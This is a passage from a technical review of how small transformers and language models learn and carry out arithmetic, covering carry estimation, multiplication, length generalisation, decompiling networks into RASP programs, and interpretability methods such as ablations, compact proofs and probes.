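The order in which a transformer learns the digits may make it more likely to estimate carries. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even though the units digit doesn't depend on a carry. They learned the digits in the same order when they had to write the units first.

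Zhao and colleagues argue that models learn the strongest correlations first during training. The thousands digit of the sum is likely to be larger if one of the four numbers starts with a 9. But a final 9 in one number doesn't make any units digit of the sum more likely than another, because that digit also depends on the other three numbers.

The other digits become easier to learn once the model has some information about the carry out of their column. In a simpler case, two digits are added, one of which is 8 and the other unknown. The last digit of their sum can be anything from 0 to 9. But if they produce a carry, the unknown digit must be at least 2, so the last digit of the sum is between 0 and 7. The 8 is therefore correlated with the last digit only once the carry is known.

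To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the models still did little better than chance on most of the lower digits. In a second experiment, they kept the correct answers but did not train the model on the thousands digit, in case the random digits had disrupted training. The lower digits again stayed at chance.

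Larger models, including one with 100 million parameters and a pretrained one with a billion, learned in the same order. Having the model write out intermediate steps, in either of two formats, changed how learning progressed, but the model still did not learn from right to left.

A model that learns the leading digit first cannot yet compute the lower digits, so it can only estimate the carry. It could replace the estimate with an exact carry later in training. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so their results do not show whether this happens.

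### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication produces larger carries than addition, and each column depends on more digits. In 47 × 86, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the model has to write 2 and carry 4. The tens give 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and adding the carry makes 84, so it writes 4 and carries 8. The hundreds give 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, and the answer is 4,042.

The noisy quantisation model does not describe the errors that language models make here. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers. The $R^2$ was −1.74, so the formula fits worse than a constant error rate.

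Across all its products, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit differed from the correct one by an even number 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A carry that is off by one cannot cause such an error. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit the waves with a period of 2 that other studies found in number representations. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. In the two highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's answers, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition.

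Small transformers can fail to learn multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer starting with the units digit. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of complete answers. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four from the thousands to the millions. A 12-layer model did no better.

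Two changes to the training solved the problem for the two-layer model:

- **Removing written steps gradually.** The training examples at first included all the intermediate results, and Bai and colleagues then removed a few more of them in each round until only the question and answer were left. The model reached 100%.
- **Adding a second training target.** At each answer digit, the model also had to predict the column's running total, such as the 84 in the example above. It reached 99% without ever seeing written steps.

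In the model that started with written steps, attention heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits, one from each number, and store information about their product. Heads in the second layer collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues conclude that the architecture can represent the solution, but that ordinary training gets stuck before the model learns how the middle digits of the answer depend on all the distant digits that affect them.

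The way the numbers are written also affects accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on the same task with the leading digit first, without written steps or a second target. The best of three models trained with a space between all the digits got 89% of answers right, while a single model trained without spaces got 1%. A transformer predicts each digit from the position before it, and Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space helps because that position no longer has to represent the previous digit as well. The spaces also give the model more positions at which to compute, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

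The successful model represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring, at the space before each answer digit. Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activation at this position for the thousands digit, usually with one from a product that had the same raw sum but a carry of 5 instead of 10. The digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases, even with the last layer running normally. Because the raw sums were the same, the activation might hold the column's total rather than the carry alone. The model's remaining errors were almost always off by one, which a small error in the angle would explain.

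Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that distant digits are the real difficulty. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are laid out on a grid, long multiplication can be done using only steps between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of up to 6 binary digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. After every step, the procedure rounds each cell to a whole number, which stops small errors from building up. Transformers learned the step perfectly on the same grid but failed when repeating it on larger grids, even with the rounding. Wei attributes this failure to softmax, whose attention weights change with the size of the grid.

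## When do trained transformers learn exact algorithms?

Some transformers, unlike those in Wei's experiment, stay accurate on inputs up to three times as long as any in their training data. Researchers can predict fairly well which tasks allow this by checking whether a short program made of transformer operations solves them. In some cases they have recovered such a program from the trained weights.

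### Programs made of transformer operations

In RASP, the small language modelled on transformer layers, one operation works like attention: each position selects some positions and averages their values. Another works like an MLP and applies a function at each position separately. There are no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In slightly simplified notation, this program finds the most frequent character in a string:

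```
shares     = aggregate(select=everything, value=token)
logits     = project(shares, matrix=identity)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

At each position, `token` is a vector with a 1 in the entry for that position's character and 0 everywhere else. The first line averages these vectors. For `b a b c`, the average is 1/2 for b and 1/4 each for a and c. The second line uses these values as logits, so b gets the highest probability. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string.

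Zhou and colleagues, who trained the transformer that counts upwards from one number to another, use a restricted version of RASP called RASP-L. Its variables are small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move one place along, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions. They conjecture that a transformer will succeed on longer inputs if a single transformer can represent the right rule for every length, the rule has a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. For example, when all the training sequences for counting upwards had the same length, the transformer did not generalise at all.

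A small change can make a task hard, as copying a string shows. If no symbol repeats, a RASP-L program can find the symbol it wrote last in the original string and copy the one after it. Transformers trained on such strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 symbols perfectly. If the string contains only a's and b's, the symbol the program wrote last occurs in many places, so the program has to calculate a position, which RASP-L doesn't allow. Transformers trained on these strings failed on longer ones. On addition and parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s), transformers did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

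Zhou and colleagues then rewrote the addition task so that it had a shorter program. They put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column and had the transformer write the units first. When training included sums of more than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. Such long chains are rare in random sums. When the transformer wrote the leading digit first, no run succeeded on the 50-digit sums until Zhou and colleagues made every chain length equally common in the training data.

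*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves part of the conjecture using C-RASP, a variant of RASP whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. It shows that if a C-RASP program solves a task, transformers trained in an idealised way will generalise to longer inputs on that task. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this idealised training as a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge to the same algorithm. Real training may not behave this way, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation so far.

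### Turning trained networks into programs

The conjecture predicts behaviour but not what the trained weights contain. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether those weights implement short programs. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, measured their accuracy on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, and tried to convert each network into a program.

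The first step rewrites the network as a program without simplifying it. The output of a first-layer attention head is an average of token vectors plus an average of position vectors, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. The program can therefore store these averages, such as the share of each symbol among the tokens a head attends to, instead of the network's internal coordinates. In deeper networks, every route through the attention heads gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. It computes exactly what the network computes, as long as a linear function can replace layer normalisation.

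The second step prunes the program with an automatic search, which replaces variables with constants wherever this hardly changes the output and swaps learned matrices for simple ones such as "same symbol" or "previous position". Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the pruned program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens. If an answer has several tokens, all of them must match.

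A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to 3 lines. The program from a one-layer network for the same task started at 56 lines and ended as the same 3 lines, shown above.

The table gives the accuracy of some of the networks:

| Task | Layers | Up to 50 tokens | 51–100 | 101–150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
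| Most frequent character | 1 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | yes |
| Counting upwards | 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | yes |
| Counting upwards | 1 | 100% | 24.0% | 0% | no |
| Copying without repeats | 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 4 | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | no |
| Parity | 4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0% | no |

Transformers generalised to longer inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and Huang and colleagues could decompile a network for each of those eight but for none of the other three. The failures on parity and binary addition are weak evidence, because those networks had not fully learned the task even at the training lengths. Pairs of networks trained on the same task provide better evidence. Both counting networks were perfect on short inputs, but only the one that generalised could be turned into a short program.

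Huang and colleagues also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Transformers generalised on 14 of them, and decompilation worked for 9 of those.

Some of the programs answer questions that accuracy alone leaves open. In the network that counts upwards, a matrix maps each number straight to the next one, so the network looks up a memorised successor and does not add one. In a network for brackets nested up to four deep, attention averages all the tokens, and an MLP allows another opening bracket only while

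$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of BoS}$$

The BoS token occurs once in every string, so its share is the unit of measurement, much as in the marked-region counter.

The network that sorts numbers comes closest to rounding. Its attention favours the smallest number above the current one but also mixes in others. An MLP then turns this mixture into a vector with a single large entry, or signals the end of the list if no number stands out. People have built this kind of correction step by hand, but here it comes just before the logits, so no later layer computes with the corrected value.

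### How exact are these programs?

In exact arithmetic, the three-line program is right for strings of any length. But it works with real-valued averages, and the trained network never converts these back into whole counts. In a string of 150 characters, a character that occurs once more than another has a share only 1/150 larger, so a small disturbance could change the answer. Errors on such near-ties would explain why the one-layer network scored 98.4% on the longest strings rather than 100%. The network therefore carries out a general program using approximate, continuous computation.

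Huang and colleagues prove that programs of this kind compute the same functions as C-RASP, which works only with counts and true-or-false values. The proof covers programs that do not use positions and whose matrix entries have a particular form, and it requires every operation to round its result to a fixed number of binary digits. They point out that real hardware does round. But it rounds too finely to correct the errors that matter here. For example, a 16-bit number stores 7.1 as about 7.1 rather than rounding it to 7.

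The 90% criterion is also too loose to establish exactness. An adder that ignored any carry passing through three or more columns would still correctly answer more than 99% of random ten-digit sums.

Failure to decompile is also weak evidence. The method worked on the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed on the network for three, which was perfect at every length tested. It failed because no linear function could replace that network's layer normalisation, and the other four failures among networks that generalised have the same cause. A network can also follow a short program that isn't general. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and could decompile three of them when they required a match only at the training lengths.

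Chance also affects what a network learns. For each of the eight tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. All ten generalised on sorting numbers and on finding the most frequent character, but only one of the ten did on counting upwards.

### Carries with three states

Addition distinguishes exact computation from estimation more clearly, because the two ways of handling carries should fail on different sums. The one-layer transformer in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) handled simple carries but failed when one carry caused another. For example, it answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1,001.

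In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers, nearly all with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. Each transformer handled numbers of one fixed length and wrote the leading digit first. Early versions failed on long chains of carries, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training questions to make these chains and other rare cases common.

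An algorithm worked out from the accurate networks puts each column into one of three states. The state is 0 if the two digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9, because the column then passes on whatever carry it receives. To combine two neighbouring columns, the algorithm keeps the left state unless it is U, in which case it takes the right state.

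In 555 + 448, the states from left to right are U, U and 1. They combine to 1, so the answer, 1,003, begins with a 1. In 555 + 444, every column adds up to 9, but no carry can enter the units column, so its state is 0. The states combine to 0, and the answer is 999. A noisy estimate would easily confuse the carry potentials at the thousands digit, which are 1.003 and 0.999, but the three-state rule is no harder to apply to these two sums than to any others.

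Several experiments support this account. The outputs of certain attention heads fall into three clusters, one for each state. In four networks that Quirke and colleagues studied closely, patching in the opposite carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it. When they gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other, the MLP that combines it with the digit sum responded with a sudden jump. This would mean the network has learned to round within a single pass. The evidence is strongest if the jump appears in the MLP's own output, because the network's final choice of digit has to switch abruptly at some point even if the MLP's output changes smoothly.

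In a five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues also kept only the 48 of 152 components that were in their map and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, whereas keeping a random set of 48 components retained none. The map therefore covers most but not all of the computation.

The most accurate networks made very few mistakes:

| Network | Digits | Errors per million questions |
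|---|---|---|
| Addition, one layer | 5 | 12,621 |
| Addition, two layers | 5 | 0 |
| Addition, two layers | 10 | 0 |
| Addition, two layers | 13 | 1 |
| Addition, two layers | 14 | 199 |
| Addition, two layers | 15 | 10 |
| Subtraction, two layers | 10 | 6,672 |

Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million on each operation they had learned. These scores are estimates from samples, unlike the complete tables for modular addition. A network that makes no errors on a million questions could still have a true error rate as high as 3.7 per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would get about 37,000 of the ten billion five-digit sums wrong.

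These networks also show signs of approximation. In the ones for 10 to 13 digits, the activations for "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with a code based on place value. If so, the larger networks may store something like the carry potential and round it only when they output the digit. One network that both adds and subtracts also predicts the sign of the answer from the first input digit, because a number that starts with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one. Quirke and colleagues note that this prediction is sometimes wrong and makes very high accuracy harder to reach.

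### Does writing down the steps make them exact?

When a transformer writes out intermediate results, it rounds each one to a token and replaces a loop with many predictions that each need only one step. Zhou and colleagues used this method to solve parity. Their transformer copied the label of each 1 and wrote a plus or minus sign to show whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. Most runs that included inputs of more than 35 symbols in training were perfectly accurate on inputs of 50 symbols.

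But a written step can still be wrong. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, count the a's in random strings of a's and b's:

| Letters in string | Direct answer | Written steps | Written steps, letters merged into tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 50.7% | 96.8% | 45.7% |
| 20–30 | 15.8% | 81.6% | 9.1% |
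| 30–40 | 7.9% | 56.1% | 2.0% |

The last column shows the results when the tokeniser grouped several letters into one token. The model then had to identify the letters in each token, and an error-free written count was of little use if it had identified them incorrectly.

The middle column shows a different problem, which is that each step became less reliable as the text grew. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on about 15 letters to 56.1% on 35 letters. If every letter carried the same independent risk of a mistake, it would have fallen only to about 93%. Even with a written count, the model has to find its place in the input, which may get harder as attention spreads out over a longer context.

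*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested seven newer models by showing them letters one at a time and asking which of two target letters had occurred more often. Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were often no better than guesses. With reasoning, all the letters had nearly equal influence on the answer. In the reasoning texts the paper examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down running counts and attended to those counts when they answered. The reasoning grew longer with the number of letters, as expected if the models process them one by one.

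This works only if the model can identify the next item. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that reasoning did not raise the median number of identical items that models could count. The input does not mark which of the identical items is the 40th, so a written "40" does not show the model where to continue. The column labels in Zhou and colleagues' addition task solve this problem.

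*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied written addition in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of post-training (the training that follows general training on text). Probes recovered the carries about equally well from the version after the first stage and from the final version, which had been trained with reinforcement learning.

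Changing those carries was much harder. Dalton tried to make the model continue as if a carry had been 1 instead of 0, or the reverse, on sums where only one digit of the answer should change. Steering along the probe's direction failed, and patching whole activations never produced the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced it in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the earlier version and 12.5% for the final one.

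These null results do not show that the model lacks a discrete carry, because the carry may be spread over more places than the interventions reached, and it is also still in the written text. When Dalton blocked attention to the written step that uses a carry, the answers changed no more often than when he blocked a random step. Blocking the preceding step as well, where the model works out the carry, disrupted the final version more than blocking a random pair of steps. Blocking both steps also disrupted other digits, so the carry may not explain the whole effect.

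Reasoning written by the final version led to more correct answers whichever version read it. Post-training therefore seems to have improved the written steps more than the way the model reads them.

### An adder with a certificate

Researchers can rule out errors in written arithmetic if each step depends on only a few symbols. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) sets up arithmetic this way for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images and uses ordinary attention in six of its 24 layers. Conventional software lays out a problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. In one pass, the model outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. The software writes these down and moves on without showing the model its earlier steps.

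The procedures for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division produce only 2,446 different views. Mohsenvand proves that the model is right on problems of every length exactly when it is right on every view. The model was right on 12 views before special training and on all of them afterwards. The smallest margin was 3.02 logits, so no answer changes as long as every logit stays within 1.51 of its measured value. The computation inside each step may well be approximate, as in modular addition, but its errors are never large enough to change the answer, and they don't carry over because the software starts each step from clean symbols.

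Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee if the model can read its earlier steps. The proof adds one attention head to an otherwise perfect model. When $n$ earlier tokens all have a certain property, the head pushes towards a wrong answer with a strength, relative to the margin, of

$$\frac{4n}{n + b}$$

where $b$ is the weight of a reference token. This is four times the fraction that the marked-region counter uses to represent its count. If $b = 305$, the strength is 0.988 at 100 tokens and 1.002 at 102. The model would therefore pass every test of up to 100 tokens and fail two tokens later. The example is artificial, but the same growth with length could occur in any model that attends to its own reasoning.

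Language models that write out their reasoning still do very well in practice. On 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits, Sketchpad got all 220 right, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 and Claude Opus 5.5 got 216. The two larger models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

Sketchpad's guarantee covers the individual steps and depends on software that lays out the problem and sets which part the model processes next. In division and square roots, the software also controls the outer loop. The model learned the tables of single steps, and people supplied most of the algorithm that connects them. A version that Mohsenvand trained to call the calculator during conversation scored 5.8 percentage points lower than the original model on school-level word problems, which also require working out which calculation to do.

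## How can a mechanism be identified from weights and activations?

Mohsenvand could certify Sketchpad's arithmetic because its model receives only 2,446 different views. Most models accept too many inputs to run them all, so researchers have to work out a model's mechanism from its weights and activations. For a small network, they usually start with the weights, which are the same for every input.

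### Reading the weights

If a network has one layer and no MLP, a few matrix products turn its weights into two tables that describe almost everything it does. Let each row of $E$ be the embedding (initial vector) of one token. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention head, and let $W_U$ turn the residual stream into logits. The tables are

$$S = E\,W_Q W_K^{\top} E^{\top}, \qquad C = E\,W_V W_O W_U$$

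Row $i$ of $S$ lists the attention scores that token $i$ gives to every token, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. Row $j$ of $C$ lists how much token $j$ adds to the logit of each answer if it gets all the attention.

As an example, take a hand-made network that should output the largest number in a sequence of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s. The embedding of the number $t$ is $(1, t)$. The scores are

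$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\1&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&1&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2&4&6\\0&2&4&6\\0&2&4&6\\0&2&4&6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the contributions to the logits are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\1&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-4&-9\\0&2&4&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-4&-9\\0&1&0&-3\\0&3&4&3\\0&5&8&9\end{pmatrix}$$

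The rows of $S$ are identical, so every token attends in the same way. Each step up in value adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4. In each row of $C$, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the network copies whatever it attends to. For the input `1 3 2`, the attention weights are 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. The logits for the answers 0 to 3 are 0, 4.7, 7.4 and 8.1, so the network correctly outputs 3.

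The tables also show where the network fails. If a sequence contains one 3 and several 2s, the answer is right only if the 3 gets more than half of the attention. It does with up to seven 2s, but with eight its share is too small and the network outputs 2. The tables therefore show that the mechanism is continuous and approximate, without anyone having to run the network.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found much the same mechanism in 151 networks trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They averaged 99.92% accuracy. The attention scores rose by about 1.24 for each step up in value, which multiplies the attention weight by 3.4. The largest number therefore gets about 53% of the attention even when the other three are one below it. With the same scores, a fourth number one below it would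 reduce its share to 46%, so these networks' weights are suited to short sequences.

The copying table was also unreliable for numbers below about 7, where the largest entry was not always on the diagonal. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one random sequence in 8,000, so a test on a few thousand random sequences could easily miss the problem.

Tables like these are complete only if the tokens' vectors reach the attention head unchanged. Position codes require extra tables, but those tables turned out to be unimportant in these networks. From the second layer on, a head's inputs are mixtures of tokens, and an MLP applies a nonlinear function between the matrices, so their product no longer describes the network. In the marked-region counter, Golkar and colleagues could read the encoder's attention from a token-by-token table, but they had to run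 the network to see what the decoder attended to.

### Looking for waves in the weights

When the tokens are numbers, a Fourier transform can reveal structure that is hard to see in a table of their embeddings. The researcher takes one coordinate of the embedding, lists its values for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and writes the list as a sum of waves. Repeating this for every coordinate shows how strong each frequency is overall. If the numbers 0 to 3 had the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all the strength would be at frequency 1, because the embeddings go round a circle once. Random embeddings would spread the strength over all the frequencies.

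A spectrum is *sparse* if a few frequencies have nearly all the strength. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 6 of the 56 possible frequencies stood out in the embedding. They applied the same transform to the weights that connect the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 possible answers, and only five of the six frequencies remained. These five reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. As with the sixth frequency, a network can represent something clearly but make little use of it later.

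A sparse spectrum does not identify the algorithm either. The clock and pizza algorithms both store numbers on a few circles but then process them differently. Yip and colleagues make this objection to earlier work by Andrey Gromov, which they say showed that each neuron's weights were roughly a single wave but gave too little evidence that trained networks followed his formula. In language models too, strong waves do not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. But Fu and colleagues also prove that no linear probe can read it without those waves, so their absence can rule out a linear code for the remainder.

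The spectrum gives some evidence of whether a code is smooth or discrete. If a network stores last digits on a single circle, the only wave has period 10. If it has a separate direction for each of the ten digits, the waves have periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, because it takes all of them to make a value that is 1 for one digit and 0 for the other nine. The main periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL were 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, which is closer to separate digits than to a single circle. But the spectrum of the weights cannot show whether a network corrects its errors, because it can compute with either kind of code without doing so.

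### Fitting a formula to every logit

Once the weights suggest an algorithm, the researcher can write it as a formula and compare it with the network's output. Comparing only the top answers is a weak test, because a memorised table, the clock formula and the pizza formula can all be right every time. The other logits are more informative. For example, if the two input numbers are a third of a turn apart on a circle, the pizza formula halves the logits from that circle and the clock formula leaves them unchanged.

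The modular addition network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, or about 1.44 million in total. The clock formula explains 95% of their variance with only five adjustable numbers, one weight for each frequency. Golkar and colleagues compared whole distributions and found that their formula captured both the peak of the counter's output and its widening.

A formula that explains 95% of the variation in a network's logits can still get some answers wrong. The unexplained 5% is an average, and it could be concentrated on input pairs where the correct answer leads by only a small margin. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's, as Nanda and colleagues did, shows what gets worse. A good fit also doesn't establish how the network computes its logits. For example, Yip and colleagues studied a pizza network whose logits looked more like those of the clock algorithm.

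The full set of logits also gives a simple test for rounding. If a network rounded the sum to a discrete value and computed its output from that value alone, 3 + 7 and 2 + 8 would produce identical logits. If the logits differ, the output depends on something besides a clean sum. Identical logits would not prove that the network rounds, however, because an error-free clock would also produce them.

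### Keeping and removing components

A formula can fit the logits even if the researcher has misidentified the components that produce them, so researchers should also test the components directly with two interventions. Keeping only the proposed components shows whether they are sufficient, and removing only those components shows whether they are necessary.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) ran both tests on small transformers that did arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages. The languages had separate tokens for the same numbers but shared the rest of the network. Each of the five training conditions combined addition with other operations in a different way and had 20 networks.

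For every pair of numbers, Riemenschneider and Frank recorded the MLP's activations at the equals sign. They wrote these as a sum of waves over the two inputs and selected the five strongest frequencies among the waves that follow the sum, or the difference when the task was subtraction. They then ran the two tests on all 12,769 pairs:

| Change to the MLP's activations | Result, averaged over the networks in each condition |
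|---|---|
| Keep only the average and the five components | accuracy of 94.1% to 100% |
| Remove only the five components | accuracy falls by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points |

Each test covers a weakness of the other. Removing components can ruin the output just because the later weights then receive activations they never received in training. It can also do no harm if other components can do the same job. Keeping the components shows that they carry enough information for the later weights to produce the answer, but the network might normally get that information from elsewhere too. And as with the decompiled programs, components that preserve 94% of the accuracy may leave out the step that handles rare cases.

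These results provide little evidence about how the networks add, because the MLP has already combined the two numbers by the time it produces its activations, and Riemenschneider and Frank chose components that vary with the result. A clock network and a pizza network could both pass these tests. Riemenschneider and Frank also note that the tests do not show that the two languages use the same frequencies or the same complete circuit.

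Another of Riemenschneider and Frank's experiments shows a limit of ablation. In the networks trained only on addition, they found the eight main directions that one language used for its answers and removed them while the network worked in the other language. Accuracy fell by 98.9 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points when they removed eight directions from a separately trained network as a control. The two languages clearly depended on the same directions. But when they read the answer from one language using the other language's output tokens, it was right only 1.1% of the time, which is about chance. The numbers were placed differently within the shared directions for each language, and the ablation could not detect this.

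### Proving a bound from the weights

Ablations usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with an average. Gross and colleagues instead assume that those parts take whatever values would do the most damage. If the network would still be right on, say, 70% of inputs, its true accuracy must be at least 70%. A *compact proof* establishes such a guarantee with far less computation than running the network on every input, which requires a correct account of how the network works.

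The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$, or 16.8 million, sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but does not explain how the network works. A shorter proof splits the network into the score table, the copying table and the direct path from the last token to the output. Because attention takes a weighted average, this proof only has to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on these simpler versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself.

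Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers and bound the parts separately:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | about $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

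Bounding each part of the network separately loses accuracy because it can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part adds −5 to the margin for input A and +5 for input B, while another adds +6 for A and −4 for B. The margin is +1 for both inputs, but adding the worst value from each part gives −5 − 4 = −9, and the proof fails. The correction in the table moves the average effect of a shared input from one part to the other before taking the worst case, which would recover the true margin of +1 here.

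Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation matched the weights more closely, so the strength of a guarantee can be used to rate an explanation. For example, proofs that treat the score table as if it depended only on the size of the attended number worked best on networks where this was closest to true.

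The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. The score table is the product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole table is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Yip and colleagues' bounds for modular addition were also much larger than the errors they measured.

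This makes approximate mechanisms especially hard to certify. They often work because many small errors partly cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel. A network that rounded between steps would be easier to certify, because a proof could show that each step's error is small enough for rounding to remove before the next step. A weak guarantee may only mean that the researcher hasn't found the right explanation, so it isn't evidence that a network doesn't round.

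### What a probe leaves open

Language models are too large for most of these methods, so researchers more often start from activations. If a probe finds the digits of a sum arranged in a circle, that is not enough to conclude that the model adds with that circle. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) splits this conclusion into four claims and tests each one.

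GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B were given sums and products of numbers up to 99. The analysis used only the problems that each model answered correctly, and took the activations at the equals sign. The 108 quantities studied included digits, carries, partial products and simple properties such as whether a number is even. A *cell* is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing method.

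| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is decodable | Its values differ more in the activations than with shuffled labels | 89% of 1,620 cells without preprocessing |
| The activations form a certain shape | A named shape fits better than a smooth curve with no repeating part | A ribbon or a torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
| The quantity owns the shape | The evidence for the shape rises after removing related quantities | 19% of 1,330 cells |
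| The output depends on the shape | Removing its directions changes the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more or less than removing random ones | about 42% of 1,330 cells |

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests, counting just the best-supported shapes.

To test the last claim, Kumar and colleagues removed either all the directions the probe had found or only the ones the shape occupied, at most five. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J, so in Llama much of the effect comes from directions outside the shape.

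The ownership test needs the most care. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may succeed because the model represents the partial product, 21. Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues listed related quantities for 46 of the 108 concepts, and they gave ownership verdicts only for these concepts. For each one, they removed the directions of all the listed quantities and fitted the shapes again, so the verdict could change with a different list.

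The test is also biased against rounded values. The column total determines the carry, with totals from 0 to 9 giving 0, totals from 10 to 19 giving 1, and so on. The average activation for a carry of 1 is therefore a weighted average of the averages for those ten totals. If the total is on the carry's list, removing its directions also removes the carry's, even if the model computed a discrete carry and used it. The answer digits and carries owned none of their 217 cells, but this is close to what the bias would produce, so it is weak evidence about whether the models round.

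Ownership was also nearly unrelated to causal use. Removing the shape's directions affected the output in 41% of the cells where the quantity owned the shape and in 42% of the cells where it did not.

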